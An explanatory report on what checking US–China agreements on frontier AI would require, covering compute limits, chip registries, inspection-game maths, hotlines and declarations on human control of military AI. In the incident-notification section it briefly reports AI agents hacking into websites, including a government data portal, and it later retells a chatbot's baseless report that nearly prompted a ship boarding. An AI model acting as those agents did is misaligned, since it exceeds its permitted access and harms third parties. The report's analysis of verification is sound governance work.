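# What checking would US–China agreements on frontier AI need?

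## What does it mean to verify a promise about AI?

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party to an agreement is keeping its commitments. It is best known from arms control. From the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with limits on nuclear weapons, at first with satellites and other remote sensors ("national technical means" in treaty language) and later also with exchanged data and visiting inspectors. The United States and China could make agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) ranging from a joint statement of principle or a hotline for accidents to a halt in training new systems. Some of these agreements would need almost no checking, while others would have little value without it.

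### Models, chips and compute

Most of the proposed agreements concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that people also use "frontier" for any model capable enough to pose large-scale risks, regardless of how it compares with other models. The definition matters when drafting a treaty because only a few developers are ever at the frontier in the first sense, while more and more reach it in the second sense as the technology spreads, which makes checking harder.

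A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which they run the program over huge amounts of data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the output improves. Fine-tuning is a later and usually smaller round of adjustment that shapes how the model behaves. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. The finished weights are stored in a computer file, which can be copied.

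Training and inference at this scale run on AI chips, specialised processors housed by the thousand in data centres. "Compute" refers both to the chips and to the amount of calculation they do. Calculation is measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make it. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak rate of roughly 10^15 FLOP a second, so ten thousand of them at full speed for 100 days would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Twenty thousand would perform the same number in 50 days. Real runs fall well short of full speed, but the total still measures the size of a run whatever its schedule. The H100 also serves as a unit for comparing chips, so a faster chip might count as two or three "H100-equivalents".

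People who study verification focus on compute because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for starting with hardware: frontier AI requires it, large clusters of it are physically conspicuous, governments can restrict access to it, engineers can measure it, and few companies have much of it or can make it (TSMC alone produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips). However, Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that newer reasoning models get more of their ability from computation during inference, so a rule that counts only training FLOP captures less of what makes a model capable than it used to.

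### Seeing, judging and responding

In *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay on arms control bodies, Ifft distinguishes monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring means collecting data relevant to an obligation. Verification, in the strict sense, is political leaders' judgement of whether the other party is meeting that obligation. Enforcement provides incentives to comply and penalties for a breach. In popular usage, one word covers both monitoring and verification, which does little harm as long as nobody mistakes the data for a judgement about compliance.

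The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar involved all three. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required each side to build its large early-warning radars on the periphery of its territory, facing outward, so that they could not support a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s, US monitoring detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and proposed a reading of "periphery" that would include Krasnoyarsk. The United States checked those claims against the treaty text and rejected them. It raised the matter in the treaty's joint commission in 1983 and published its finding the next year. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian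 Arms Control*, doubt that the radar had much military value, but the United States pursued the case because the breach raised questions about every other Soviet commitment.

The US–Soviet treaties had no independent body to settle disputes, so each government reached its own conclusions about compliance. Podvig and Woolf trace many of the early disputes to vague treaty language. An AI agreement could easily have the same problem. For example, a monitor could not check a promise to "develop AI responsibly" because it doesn't specify anything to look for. Harack and colleagues exclude promises about beliefs or intentions from their analysis because no observation could settle whether they were kept. They also exclude promises whose fulfilment is obvious to everyone, such as publishing a model. Verification is useful for the promises in between, where a breach would leave evidence that someone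 has to go and find.

### When a rival's word is enough

Suppose both governments would rather that neither built some dangerous kind of model than that both did. Each may still do best by building it while the other holds back, and worst by holding back while the other builds it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round it pushes both governments to build the model. Scher and Thiergart describe the version that applies to AI, in which the benefits of greater capability go mainly to the country that develops it, while the catastrophic risks fall on everyone. A government that thinks the risks are fairly low can therefore convince itself to race, and its rival, knowing this, has little reason to accept a pledge of restraint without checking it.

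A government that wrongly believes it has dealt with a threat is also unlikely to try other remedies, as an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) argued. An agreement that nobody can check may itself tempt the other side to cheat. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that AI developers' reports about their own systems do not replace outside oversight.

Many promises do not have this structure, though. According to Podvig and Woolf, some arms control treaties mostly committed the parties to forces they would have chosen anyway. Before the 1972 treaty limited missile defences, for instance, both sides had already concluded that the systems cost too much and did too little. Cheating on such a treaty would have brought little military benefit. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought it unlikely that covert violations would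 seriously threaten them. They took the opposite view of chemical weapons, and according to Harack and colleagues, negotiators took decades to reach an agreement on those because they had to solve the verification problem first.

For any AI measure, it is useful to ask what a party would gain by breaking it in secret. A government that has agreed to warn its rival of an AI accident that could look like an attack usually wants the warning to arrive, but one that has agreed to stop training larger models may give up military and commercial advantage every month it complies. The incentive to cheat can also change over time. A ceiling on training compute requires no sacrifice while no developer wants to exceed it, but a large one once a developer does.

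### How much detection deters cheating

Inspections deter a violation, in the terms of the game-theoretic paper *Timely inspection and deterrence*, when the inspected party expects to gain less by cheating than by behaving legally. This can be put as a formula. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the other side finds a violation in time to respond. Let G be the gain from cheating undetected and L the loss on being caught, both measured against complying, which counts as zero. A cheat then gains G with probability 1 − d and loses L with probability d, so the expected value of cheating is (1 − d)G − dL. That is negative, and cheating does not pay, when

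d > G / (G + L)

If the gain from cheating, G, is 10 and the penalty for getting caught, L, is 5, the detection probability has to exceed 10/15, or about 0.67. Only the ratio of G to L matters. If the gain is only 1, as with a promise the party nearly wants to keep, a probability of about 0.17 is enough. If the gain is 100, the probability has to exceed about 0.95. Perhaps the most important case is L = 0, where there is verification but no enforcement. Verification then doesn't deter cheating, because the cheat expects to gain unless detection is certain, and even certain detection leaves the cheat no worse off than before.

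Nobody can reliably estimate G and L for a frontier model, and each government would have to guess at the other's values. The detection probability also depends on the method of cheating, and a cheater will pick the one inspectors are worst at finding. The formula is still useful because it requires anyone who calls a measure "verifiable" to say how large a temptation the checks must overcome.

### What a clean result proves

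A second calculation deals with assurance, the confidence that the evidence justifies. Suppose that before any checking one side puts the chance that the other is complying at 0.7. It looks for violations and finds none. Assume for now that there are no false alarms, so that a complying party always comes up clean. A violating party comes up clean with probability 1 − d. By Bayes' rule, the belief in compliance after a clean result is

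0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − d))

With d = 0, the answer is still 0.70, because the search could not have found anything. It rises to 0.82 with d = 0.5 and to 0.96 with d = 0.9. The statement "We have seen no violations" is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how likely the search was to find one if there had been one.

Monitoring produces false alarms in practice. Ifft recalls Cold War enthusiasts who mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites. With AI, an inspector might mistake a burst of power use from weather forecasting at a data centre for a forbidden training run. Statisticians treat false alarms and missed violations as the two kinds of error in any test. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents inspection as an extension of that testing problem to an opponent who may be trying to fool the tester. Given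 the same evidence, an inspector who is quicker to raise an alarm misses fewer violations but accuses more innocent parties.

Suppose a complying party sets off an alarm 10% of the time, and d is still 0.9. A clean result supports almost as much confidence in compliance as before (0.95 instead of 0.96), but a single alarm no longer proves a violation. After an alarm, a side that began with 0.7 confidence in its rival's compliance should still see about a one-in-five chance that the rival is innocent. If it began at 0.95, the rival is still more likely innocent than guilty, by roughly two to one. False alarms also weaken deterrence, since a party that may be punished while complying has less reason to comply. If a false accusation brings the same loss L as a true one, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 0.67 to 0.70. This alone is a reason to have some way of asking for an explanation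 before anyone imposes a penalty, like the commission that heard the Krasnoyarsk complaint.

### Why speed matters

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) describes an inspector who aims to deter violations and, if deterrence fails, to detect them as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability. Models differ in how they count delay. In *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) assume that the inspector's loss grows steadily with the time between violation and detection. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses a "critical time", after which detection no longer serves the agreement's purpose. Nuclear experts similarly use "breakout time", the time a state would need to make a weapon, to judge how often inspectors must visit.

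The critical-time picture seems to fit AI training better. The Soviet Union could undo its violation at Krasnoyarsk, but a trained model is a file, and once it has been copied, nobody can show convincingly that every copy is gone. Suppose a forbidden run takes three months and monitoring has a 20% chance of catching it in any one month. If the months are independent, the chance of catching it before it ends is only 49%, below the 67% in the example above. If the run takes six months, the same monitoring has a 74% chance of catching it, which is enough. Treating the months as independent is optimistic, because a hiding place that works one month will probably work the next.

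Delay also lets a violator keep part of its gain. If G = 10 and L = 5 again, and the violator has already secured half of its gain when it is caught, it keeps 5 and loses 5. It therefore breaks even if detection is certain and comes out ahead on average if detection is less than certain.

One answer is to slow violations down as well as watch for them. Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming to make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a three-month project would need 25 years. They add that weaker measures can still be useful when combined.

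Fast detection can partly substitute for goodwill. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation lasts if each side expects to meet the other again and to be punished for defecting. Harack and colleagues point out that even fairly impatient sides may find cooperation worthwhile when they can detect a defection and respond to it quickly.

### Why certainty is out of reach

When the US Senate considered the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1988, the negotiator Paul Nitze told senators that its verification measures gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence". Secretary of State George Shultz testified that there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification". Podvig and Woolf describe the working standard from the 1970s onward as detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. Smaller breaches could still cause disputes, but treaty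 designers did not have to guarantee catching every one.

Part of the difficulty in verifying a promise about AI is logical. A state can prove that it has a data centre by showing it to visitors, but to prove that it has no hidden one, it would have to rule out every place where one might be. Inspectors who find nothing may have gone to the wrong site or come on the wrong day. A state could help by giving inspectors more access, but that also exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

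AI offers a partial solution to the problem, because chips are finite. Harack and colleagues argue that the more of its chips a country can account for, the less it can be doing with the rest, although secret chip production would make the count inaccurate. For this to work, the remainder has to be small. If a country with a million AI chips accounted for 95% of them, the other 50,000 could still complete the 100-day, 10,000-chip training run described earlier in about 20 days.

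## Which measures have been proposed, and what would have to be checked for each?

The two governments have already agreed to the mildest measures. In 2024 they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". When Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in September 2026, the two leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese account added that "AI must be kept under human control". Before the summit, US officials had also proposed using the dialogue to give notice of AI incidents that affect national security. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes such steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, reduce secrecy between rivals and don't limit what either may build.

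Other proposals concern testing. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri argues that incident notices only help after something has gone wrong, so the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

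Researchers and campaigners have proposed much more demanding measures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight documents, four of them proposals with specific compute limits and four of them studies of verification. Seven include a register of where AI chips are, and five include reports on how developers use compute. The four proposals' caps on a single training run range from 10^24 FLOP, in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) by Aaron Scher and others, to 10^27 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would reach the lower cap in 28 hours and the higher one in a little over three years. Some have also proposed a complete pause. In Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart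 it in 2040.

### From a promise to something a checker can look for

Five steps sort these measures by the checking they need. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP on training serves as the example.

1. Write the obligation as a claim that could be false, such as "Since January, no developer in country A has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP".
2. Say what a violation would look like. A developer might run an oversized job and misreport its length, split the job between several data centres, or use a data centre that nobody declared.
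3. Locate the evidence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists three things worth knowing: where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Employees who know about the violation are another source.
4. Name the lowest access level that reaches the evidence. A satellite may find the building but can't tell a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP from one of 2 × 10^25, so this ceiling needs at least devices in the data centre or inspectors.
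5. Estimate the warning, meaning the time between the first usable evidence and the point at which a response no longer helps. The same 10,000 chips would pass this ceiling in under twelve days.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) did something like the first two steps for a range of possible rules, rewriting each as a property of models, data or code. A halt is easy to rewrite this way, because a developer that broke it would have a new, more capable model with a suspect training history. A limit on military models is harder. It might become a restriction on training with weapons data, but a narrow military application often needs only a small model, and their methods are for thousands of chips running for months. They also point out that a government could verify that a model stayed below X operations without knowing whether X was the right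 number to address the danger.

How quickly monitoring must detect cheating can change during the life of an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which both countries keep adding chips but neither trains more capable models. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have many more chips to use. Monitoring that takes eight months to detect a secret programme would therefore leave four months to respond at first and none by the end of the second year. These figures come from an illustrative scenario in which compute doubles every six months, and a different growth rate would change them.

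### How far a check has to reach

Sorting measures by access goes back to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), in which Wasil, Reed and colleagues grouped ten ways of detecting violations by whose permission each one needs. Five need no permission from the country under suspicion: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Wasil and colleagues call these "national technical means", using the arms control term a little more broadly than usual. Three are "access-dependent", because inspectors have to visit data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two are chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden uses. These are "hardware-dependent" and need the agreement of major chip manufacturers.

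Wasil and colleagues looked for a precedent for each method and a way around it. For example, the closest precedent for a chip that reports forbidden training is a graphics card, sold by Nvidia, that could detect when its owner was using it to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. To avoid detection, a state could bury a data centre and pump the heat into a large body of water, or build one inside a power plant, where its electricity use would be hard to notice. Wasil and colleagues concluded that national technical means can find large infrastructure but are poor at revealing what software runs on it. Inspections reveal more, but the suspected country has to allow them.

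Koopmanschap and Barten's classification covers only two violations, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. They left checks on safety evaluations and on the use of finished models for later work, so more than half of the measures described above fall outside the classification. The category of methods that need no permission is also a bit loose. Energy monitoring can mean stealing data about the grid or attaching meters to it, and they count energy monitoring as needing the electricity company's cooperation.

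A scale with five access levels can take in all the measures:

- **None.** There is nothing to observe, or each side finds out in the ordinary course of events.
- **Outside observation.** One side uses satellites, intercepted communications, customs records, informants or tests of products that anyone can buy.
- **Supplied information.** The other side hands over chip inventories, test reports or notices. These are self-reports unless something else confirms them.
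- **Installed devices.** Chip features, power meters or network taps collect evidence inside the other country's data centres.
- **Inspectors on site.** Foreign or international staff visit the data centre, laboratory or factory.

Each country can observe the other from outside without its consent, but observation works better with consent. Scher's draft treaty has the United States and China each run an independent verification effort built on its intelligence services, and it borrows a clause from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in which each party promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means. Evidence from outside can also lead to a visit. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) required a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production after receiving intelligence about it.

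Inspectors sometimes see less than devices do. According to a summary by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools. Inspectors can count chips and watch for anyone moving them, but devices are better placed to record what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart argue, however, that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready yet. In their example, inspectors count chips and set up cameras in place of using chips that report their own location. Whether inspectors or devices count as the "lowest" level therefore depends partly on what engineers have built and partly on which intrusion a government minds less.

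Some later studies began with the agreement instead of the method. Scher and Thiergart organised theirs around three policy goals. One of these, confirming that an evaluation used the right model, addresses a gap in Wasil and colleagues' work. Harack and colleagues rated families of agreements by how soon governments could verify them. They judged that governments could verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks today, provided that the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. They thought it would take five years of serious effort before rules on data-centre computation could be verified.

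Another change was to ask whether the checks together leave a way to cheat undetected. Baker and colleagues separate declared uses of compute from undeclared ones and identify four things to verify: that developers produced their models and outputs as they claimed, that those models have the required properties, that known data centres have no unexplained use, and that nobody has hidden data centres. If three of the checks each have a detection probability of 0.9 and the fourth has 0.2, a cheater will choose the route covered by the fourth, so the whole arrangement has a detection probability of about 0.2. A list of ten methods can obscure this weakness, because several of them may cover the same route.

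The most recent taxonomies also cover readiness and scale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Koopmanschap and Barten asked at what facility size each kind of control stops working. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because satellites reliably detect facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but much smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. Their analysis doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, so it probably understates the difficulty of a bilateral agreement.

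### The measures in one table

The table applies the five steps to eleven measures. The last column is based on the assumption that the check works and does not indicate how likely that is.

| Measure | Proposed or agreed by | What a violation would look like | Lowest access level that reaches the evidence | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | China's account of the September 2026 summit | Nothing specific | None | None |
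| Human control of military decisions | Both governments, for nuclear use, 2024 | A system can launch a weapon without a real human decision | Inspectors on site, and perhaps not even they | Probably none |
| Hotline | Both governments, September 2026 | Nobody with authority answers | None, since either side can send a test message | Immediate, if they test it regularly |
| Incident notification | US officials, September 2026 | A serious incident goes unreported | Outside observation if the incident crosses the border, inspectors if it stays in a laboratory | None before the incident |
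| Exchange of testing practices | Scott Bessent, November 2026 | One side withholds or falsifies its methods | Supplied information | Little needed |
| Pledge to evaluate before release | Gilad Abiri, November 2026, as part of wider duties before release | The developer skips the tests or runs them on a different model | Supplied information for the report, devices or inspectors for its truth | Until release, if the report is due earlier |
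| Capability ceiling on released models | Baker and colleagues, as a possible rule | A released model exceeds the agreed level of danger | Outside observation after release, devices or inspectors before it | None if the check comes after release |
| Notice of large training runs | A US executive order of 2023, for domestic use only | A developer doesn't report a run | Supplied information for the notices, devices or inspectors for omissions | At most the rest of the run |
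| Chip registry | Seven of the eight documents compared by Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips are missing from the register | Supplied information for the list, inspectors or devices for its accuracy | Potentially long, since a cheat must collect chips before using them |
| Training compute limit | Four of the same eight | A run passes the limit, perhaps across several sites | Installed devices or inspectors | Hours to years, depending on the limit |
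| Training moratorium | AI Futures Project | Any forbidden run, in a known or a hidden data centre | Installed devices or inspectors, with outside observation for hidden sites | Shrinks as chips accumulate |

Some of these categories overlap. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues put the training compute of the most powerful models at about 10^25 FLOP. The lowest limit in the four proposals is a tenth of that, so it would work as a moratorium for any developer near the frontier. The registry overlaps with both limits and moratoriums, since a government that agrees to either must know where the chips are and will probably need a registry to do so.

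### One promise, worded three ways

A change in wording can move a promise from one end of the table to the other. Suppose both governments want to stop developers from releasing any model that can help build a bioweapon.

Stated as a principle, the agreement might read, "Both sides oppose the use of AI to develop biological weapons." This belongs in the first row because nothing done in a laboratory could make the statement false, and a developer could release any model without breaching it.

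As a testing duty, it might read: "Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a developer must run an agreed set of biology tests and send the results to both governments." This duty belongs with the pledge to evaluate, and a developer could violate it in two ways. It could fail to send a report, which is easy to notice when a well-known developer launches a product, or it could send a false one, for example by testing a safer version than the one it releases. Ruling out a false report requires showing that the tested and released models are the same, which a document alone can't do. The duty also leaves a gap, because a developer could report an alarming result and release the model anyway without violating it.

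A capability ceiling closes the gap: "No developer may release a model that raises a novice's success rate on agreed laboratory tasks by more than 10 percentage points." The checker then has to establish what a model can do, and nobody has a good instrument for that. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares this with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, whose inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons. Trained experts could independently validate those readings against objective standards. There is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens, so even with full access to the model, two honest laboratories might disagree about whether it breaches the ceiling.

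A breach of the ceiling may also be discovered too late. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can test the model, and someone will probably discover the breach. But by then no one can recall the copies, so the chance of detecting the breach in time can be close to zero even if everyone eventually hears about it. The problem is smaller for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, since the developer can withdraw it.

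Baker and colleagues describe a rule that combines the duty with the ceiling. Developers would test how much a frontier model widens access to weapons of mass destruction and would have to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it at scale. This seems the best version on substance, but it has the checking problems of both. Scher and Thiergart instead chose a limit on training compute as their example, because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough to specify something closer to the real goal. A drafter who wants something measurable may well settle on a similar rule, which would be easier to check but only loosely connected to bioweapons.

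### Where the simple ranking fails

The table runs roughly from modest measures that need little checking to drastic ones that need a lot, but several rows don't fit this pattern.

The hotline needs no compliance checks in the usual sense, because a caller knows immediately if nobody answers. Both sides still need evidence that it works, which they can get by sending regular test messages and confirming that the recipient can reach someone with authority. They also have to agree on when to use it. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted by The Straits Times, wants to know who sits at each end and whether an "incident" includes a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

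Incident notification could use the same line, but it's much harder to check, because silence may mean either that nothing happened or that someone is hiding an incident. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Attacks of that kind can leave traces in the victims' systems, but an accident that stays inside a laboratory may leave nothing a foreign government can see. Harack and colleagues rate agreements on detecting and responding to computational emergencies as unverifiable today and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of work.

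Human control of nuclear weapons is the most misleading row, because the promise needs verification but reads like a statement of principle and doesn't require either side to dismantle anything. A secret breach could be extremely dangerous, and the evidence would lie in command systems that neither military is likely to open to the other. Even access to the software might not show whether humans are really in control, if an officer approves every recommendation within seconds. Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of AI-enabled weapons as verifiable to a "very limited" extent today and to a "limited" extent after five years of effort. Both governments may well keep this promise out of self-interest, which would be a reason to trust them without being able to check.

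Checking a requirement to give notice of large training runs would take the same evidence as checking a ban, although notice looks far gentler, because a hidden run above the threshold would breach either measure. Developers would have less to gain from evading a notice requirement, since complying would mean giving up some secrecy rather than the model itself. Notices could therefore be useful with much weaker checks, although those checks don't exist yet either. The US order of 2023, which required developers to report large training runs until it was revoked in January 2025, showed that a government can administer such a scheme. But Ansari found that the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and that nobody had tested this kind of reporting against a party determined to hide a run.

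## What are declarations and hotlines worth if nobody checks them?

Since 2024, the United States and China have talked about AI risk, endorsed human control over some uses of force and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. None of these steps included a way to check compliance. Some can still work without one, depending on what each side would gain by ignoring them.

### The record since 2024

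Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in 2023 that their governments would discuss AI, as Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, recalls in an article for the news site HK01. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. An analysis from Fudan University describes that round as an exchange about diplomacy and science. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover early warning, target selection or conventional weapons. More than two years after the Geneva meeting, it was still the last official AI dialogue, a gap that Xiao (2026) called remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

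Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a new dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, at trade talks in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of it. China's commerce ministry counts a session at those talks as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead both the trade negotiations and the AI dialogue.

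The table compares the two governments' published accounts of the September summit, with the November understanding in the last row. The American wording for September comes from the White House fact sheet, as reported in Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

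| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | A dialogue on AI-related risks and benefits, with the next round in November |
| Incidents, September | A "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
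| Military decisions, November | Bessent, on television: no major operation without human involvement | Xi: the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" |

The September accounts match closely, and neither defines an incident or obliges anyone to report one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The difference over names could matter if someone later argued that an ordinary chatbot's mistake was not a "super intelligence" incident.

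The November accounts differ more. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second rule is narrower, since most military decisions don't launch a major operation. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems.

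The next dialogue round was supposed to follow within days. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue to open") reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but no public account of a meeting on that date has come to light. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, called the status of both the dialogue and the notification mechanism unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject at the Shenzhen summit. The two sides have agreed to set up a channel, but there is no public evidence so far that they have done so.

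### Why an unchecked promise can still change behaviour

Many promises about AI don't involve a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each government would rather keep humans in charge of its weapons if its rival does the same, but fears being the slower side if the rival automates. For one of them, the outcome is worth 10 if both keep humans in charge, 7 if it automates alone, 5 if both automate, and 0 if only the rival automates. If the rival keeps humans in charge with probability p, keeping them in charge too is worth 10p on average, and automating is worth 7p + 5(1 − p). Keeping humans in charge is therefore the better choice when p is above 0.625.

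A government that puts p at 0.5 will therefore automate, even though both governments would prefer that neither did. If a declaration raises its estimate to 0.7, the government will hold back, even if no inspections have taken place.

But a government planning to automate also does better if its rival holds back, since it gets 7 instead of 5. It would sign the same declaration, so the signature is weak evidence of its plans. Declarations are more informative when neither side benefits from misleading the other. For example, if the two governments agree on a format for incident messages, neither gains by secretly using a different one.

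Reputation can help with the harder cases. Suppose a broken promise has a 20% chance of becoming public, through a leak or an accident, and exposure would reduce the violator's payoff by 5. The expected payoff from automating then falls by 1, and the threshold for p falls from 0.625 to 0.5. But this penalty requires a promise that others can quote. If China automated a strike, it could say it had never published the commitment Bessent described. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is narrower but harder to disown.

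A promise that no outsider checks can still help officials inside the government that made it. An official who wants a rule requiring human approval of strikes can cite the leader's words against a military service that wants faster weapons. The phrase "under human control" gives a Chinese official something to quote but doesn't say which decisions the rule should cover. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also pointed to domestic action, telling VOA that the two countries should discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system.

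### Why outsiders can't see who decided

A satellite can detect aircraft taking off, and an intercepted message may reveal an order. Neither shows whether a commander weighed the evidence, approved a machine's recommendation without reading it, or had no part in the decision.

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?") retells a CNN report that shows how little "human involvement" might guarantee. An American military analyst reportedly used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment, so the details are uncertain. If the account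 is right, a human stopped the operation, but boarding the ship on the strength of that baseless report would also have satisfied Bessent's rule, because humans would have ordered it.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with humans. He also said that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. Pausing for a human decision would work against that goal. Centrum.cz asks whether one approval for a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

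Speed is about the only outward clue to whether a person approved each response. If a force answered hundreds of separate attacks within a second or two, a person could hardly have approved each one. But a commander might have switched on the automatic mode beforehand, which Bessent's wording seems to allow. A military could also keep a confirmation step in its software in peacetime and remove it on the first day of a war. Observers at exercises could see how the system normally works, but they couldn't rule out that change.

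### A channel is not a duty to notify

A communication line is much easier to test than a declaration. The Washington–Moscow hotline, set up in 1963, carried hourly test messages. The two governments could run unannounced drills on an AI line and record how long it takes to get an acknowledgement and then to reach someone who can act. They would also need authentication, such as codes exchanged in advance, because a forged alert could start a crisis. A line that failed one time in ten would have only about an 8% chance of answering all 24 unannounced tests in a year (0.9^24), so a perfect record would be decent evidence that the line works.

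Having a hotline does not show that anyone will answer it in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing declined. A government may refuse a call because it has not yet decided what to say or because it wants to send a message by staying silent. A technical line between named duty officers is therefore more promising than one that connects only ministers, because duty officers can pass on facts without negotiating.

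A duty to report every serious incident is different because each country is in effect claiming that it has had no serious incidents except those it reported. Drills can't test that claim, and a lack of reports is surprisingly weak evidence for it.

Suppose the United States starts with 0.7 confidence that China would report a serious incident, and thinks there is an even chance that one occurs in any given quarter. An honest China reports whatever happens, while a dishonest one never reports. If a quarter passes in silence, confidence in China's honesty falls:

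(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.54

After a second quarter without reports, it is about 0.37. A clean inspection raises confidence because the inspector looked and found nothing, but here nobody has looked, and the expected reports haven't arrived. An honest country that was lucky enough to have nothing to report would look worse each quarter.

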